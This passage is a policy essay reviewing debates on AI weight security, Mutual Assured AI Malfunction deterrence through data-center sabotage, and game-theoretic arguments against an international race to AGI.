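Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, shares this fear but reaches a different conclusion about speed. Harjas argues that the United States should not let its companies push ahead until they can keep state hackers out. If an AI that could do research better than people were stolen, Harjas reasons, the American lead would disappear just when the companies needed it to work on safety. As evidence of weak security, Harjas cites Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI, which involved two employee accounts, though getting into those is still some way from copying the weights.

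The most serious objection is that the delay could make the developer lose the race that the security was meant to help it win. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that security strong enough to stop a superpower would set a developer back by years and make it lose talent and competitiveness. One reply, from Harjas's argument, is that speed is worth little if a rival can steal what it produces. That holds if theft is nearly certain without the extra security. But if the chance of theft is 30%, protection cannot lower it by the 40 percentage points that the leader in the earlier example would need.

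Engineers may be able to avoid some of the delay. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities that would run finished models and protect them from the most capable states. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, uses hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, and relies on mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified. RAND says developers could build such facilities today with proven technology. The facilities would protect a model in use, but not the research on the next one, where strict security causes the most delay.

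### Mutual threats of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose moderate security, combined with threats. They expect that no powerful state would let a rival build superintelligence and gain the power to dominate others, so states would threaten to sabotage any project that came close. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists the means of sabotage as cyberattacks on foreign data centers and, at the extreme, physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

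Under this arrangement, a developer can have too much security. Barnett and Scher explain that security must be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for states to see and interfere with one another's progress. That is roughly level 3 on RAND's scale. By this standard, the leading American companies need only modest improvements.

The proposal seems to require less weakness than this, because stealing a model and disabling a data center are different operations. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) notes that the largest data centers are too big and too hot to hide easily underground, and that other states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. A developer could therefore protect its weights very well and still be exposed to sabotage. But *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025)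 warns that if hacking were no longer possible, deterrence would depend on missile strikes, which a state might launch because it wrongly believed that a data center was training a dangerous model.

Critics also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who argue that a state loses about as much by halting its program as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well continue.

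For example, suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, a project costs 10, and rivals would succeed in sabotaging it 80% of the time. Going ahead is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 on average, and halting is worth nothing, so the state goes ahead. It would halt only if sabotage succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states should aim the threat at the most dangerous methods, above all letting AI systems design their successors with no human involvement. A state that gives up those methods could still develop AI more slowly. If the slower path is worth 15 in the example, the state prefers it, even though sabotage is no more reliable than before. They add that a state determined to go ahead would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. The reply works only if the slower path stays valuable and rivals would leave it alone.

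Rivals must also be able to tell which path a state is on. Nuclear deterrence has a clear line, the launch of a nuclear attack. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has nothing similar. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that states would struggle to observe one another's progress reliably. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for a treaty that states would enforce by bombing rogue data centers similarly requires a level of progress that outsiders can detect and stop in time.

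Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence often works without precise lines. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. They also expect a fully automated research effort to take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks. Past experience can't settle this, because no state or company has yet gone through such a process. If Abecassis is right, threats would have to apply to much earlier stages of development, where they would be harder to justify and would interrupt more work that is harmless.

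### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether a state gains from racing at all. They oppose the view that the first country to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of thinking, can dominate the rest. They express this view as a prisoner's dilemma and then revise two of its payoffs. The table shows the payoffs to one side.

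| | Rival does not race | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Original: do not race | 3 | 0 |
| Original: race | 4 | 2 |
| Revised: do not race | 3 | 0 |
| Revised: race | 3 | 1 |

They lower the payoff when both sides race because haste makes catastrophe more likely. If racing doubles the speed of progress, for example, safety researchers have half as long to work with the AI systems at each level of capability. Several of the dangers, including deliberate misuse and a preventive war by a country that fears losing, would remain even if researchers learned to make AI do what its developers intend.

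They assign a lower payoff to racing alone because domination would probably require a very large lead, which is hard to keep. A rival that falls behind can steal the leader's weights, if it has the skill to use them, or sabotage the leader's data centers. Poor security is thus part of their case against racing. By the same reasoning, a leader with excellent security has more to gain from racing, so a government that wants to avoid a race can't rely on security alone.

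Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy with the revised payoffs. But racing still does better than restraint if the rival races, and at least as well if it doesn't. Their opponents can easily reply that the other side will race anyway.

They answer that no country is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too. Under the revised numbers, restraint is the better choice if it reduces the rival's chance of racing by more than a third, for example from 90% to below 60%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only as a ranking of outcomes, so the one-third figure is also only an illustration. But the disagreement does depend on how much one country's restraint affects the other's behavior.

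Their evidence that it could affect China's is mostly indirect. In 2025 they saw no AGI race under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. They also cite a study that found no public evidence of China pursuing such a race. The dispute over distillation in 2026 fits this picture less well, although a country unwilling to pay for a race might also copy a leader's models cheaply. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put more weight on agreements that each side can verify and enforce than on one country hoping that others will copy its restraint.

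A few researchers associated with RAND suggest preparing for AGI without trying to win the race or stop it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A July 2026 RAND report argues that a country or company that loses the sprint to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it copes better with the disruption AI causes.

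In the budget formula, resilience raises t, because a resilient country keeps more of its position if it loses its lead. Theft and finishing second therefore do it less harm. But resilience would help little if the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others before they had time to recover.
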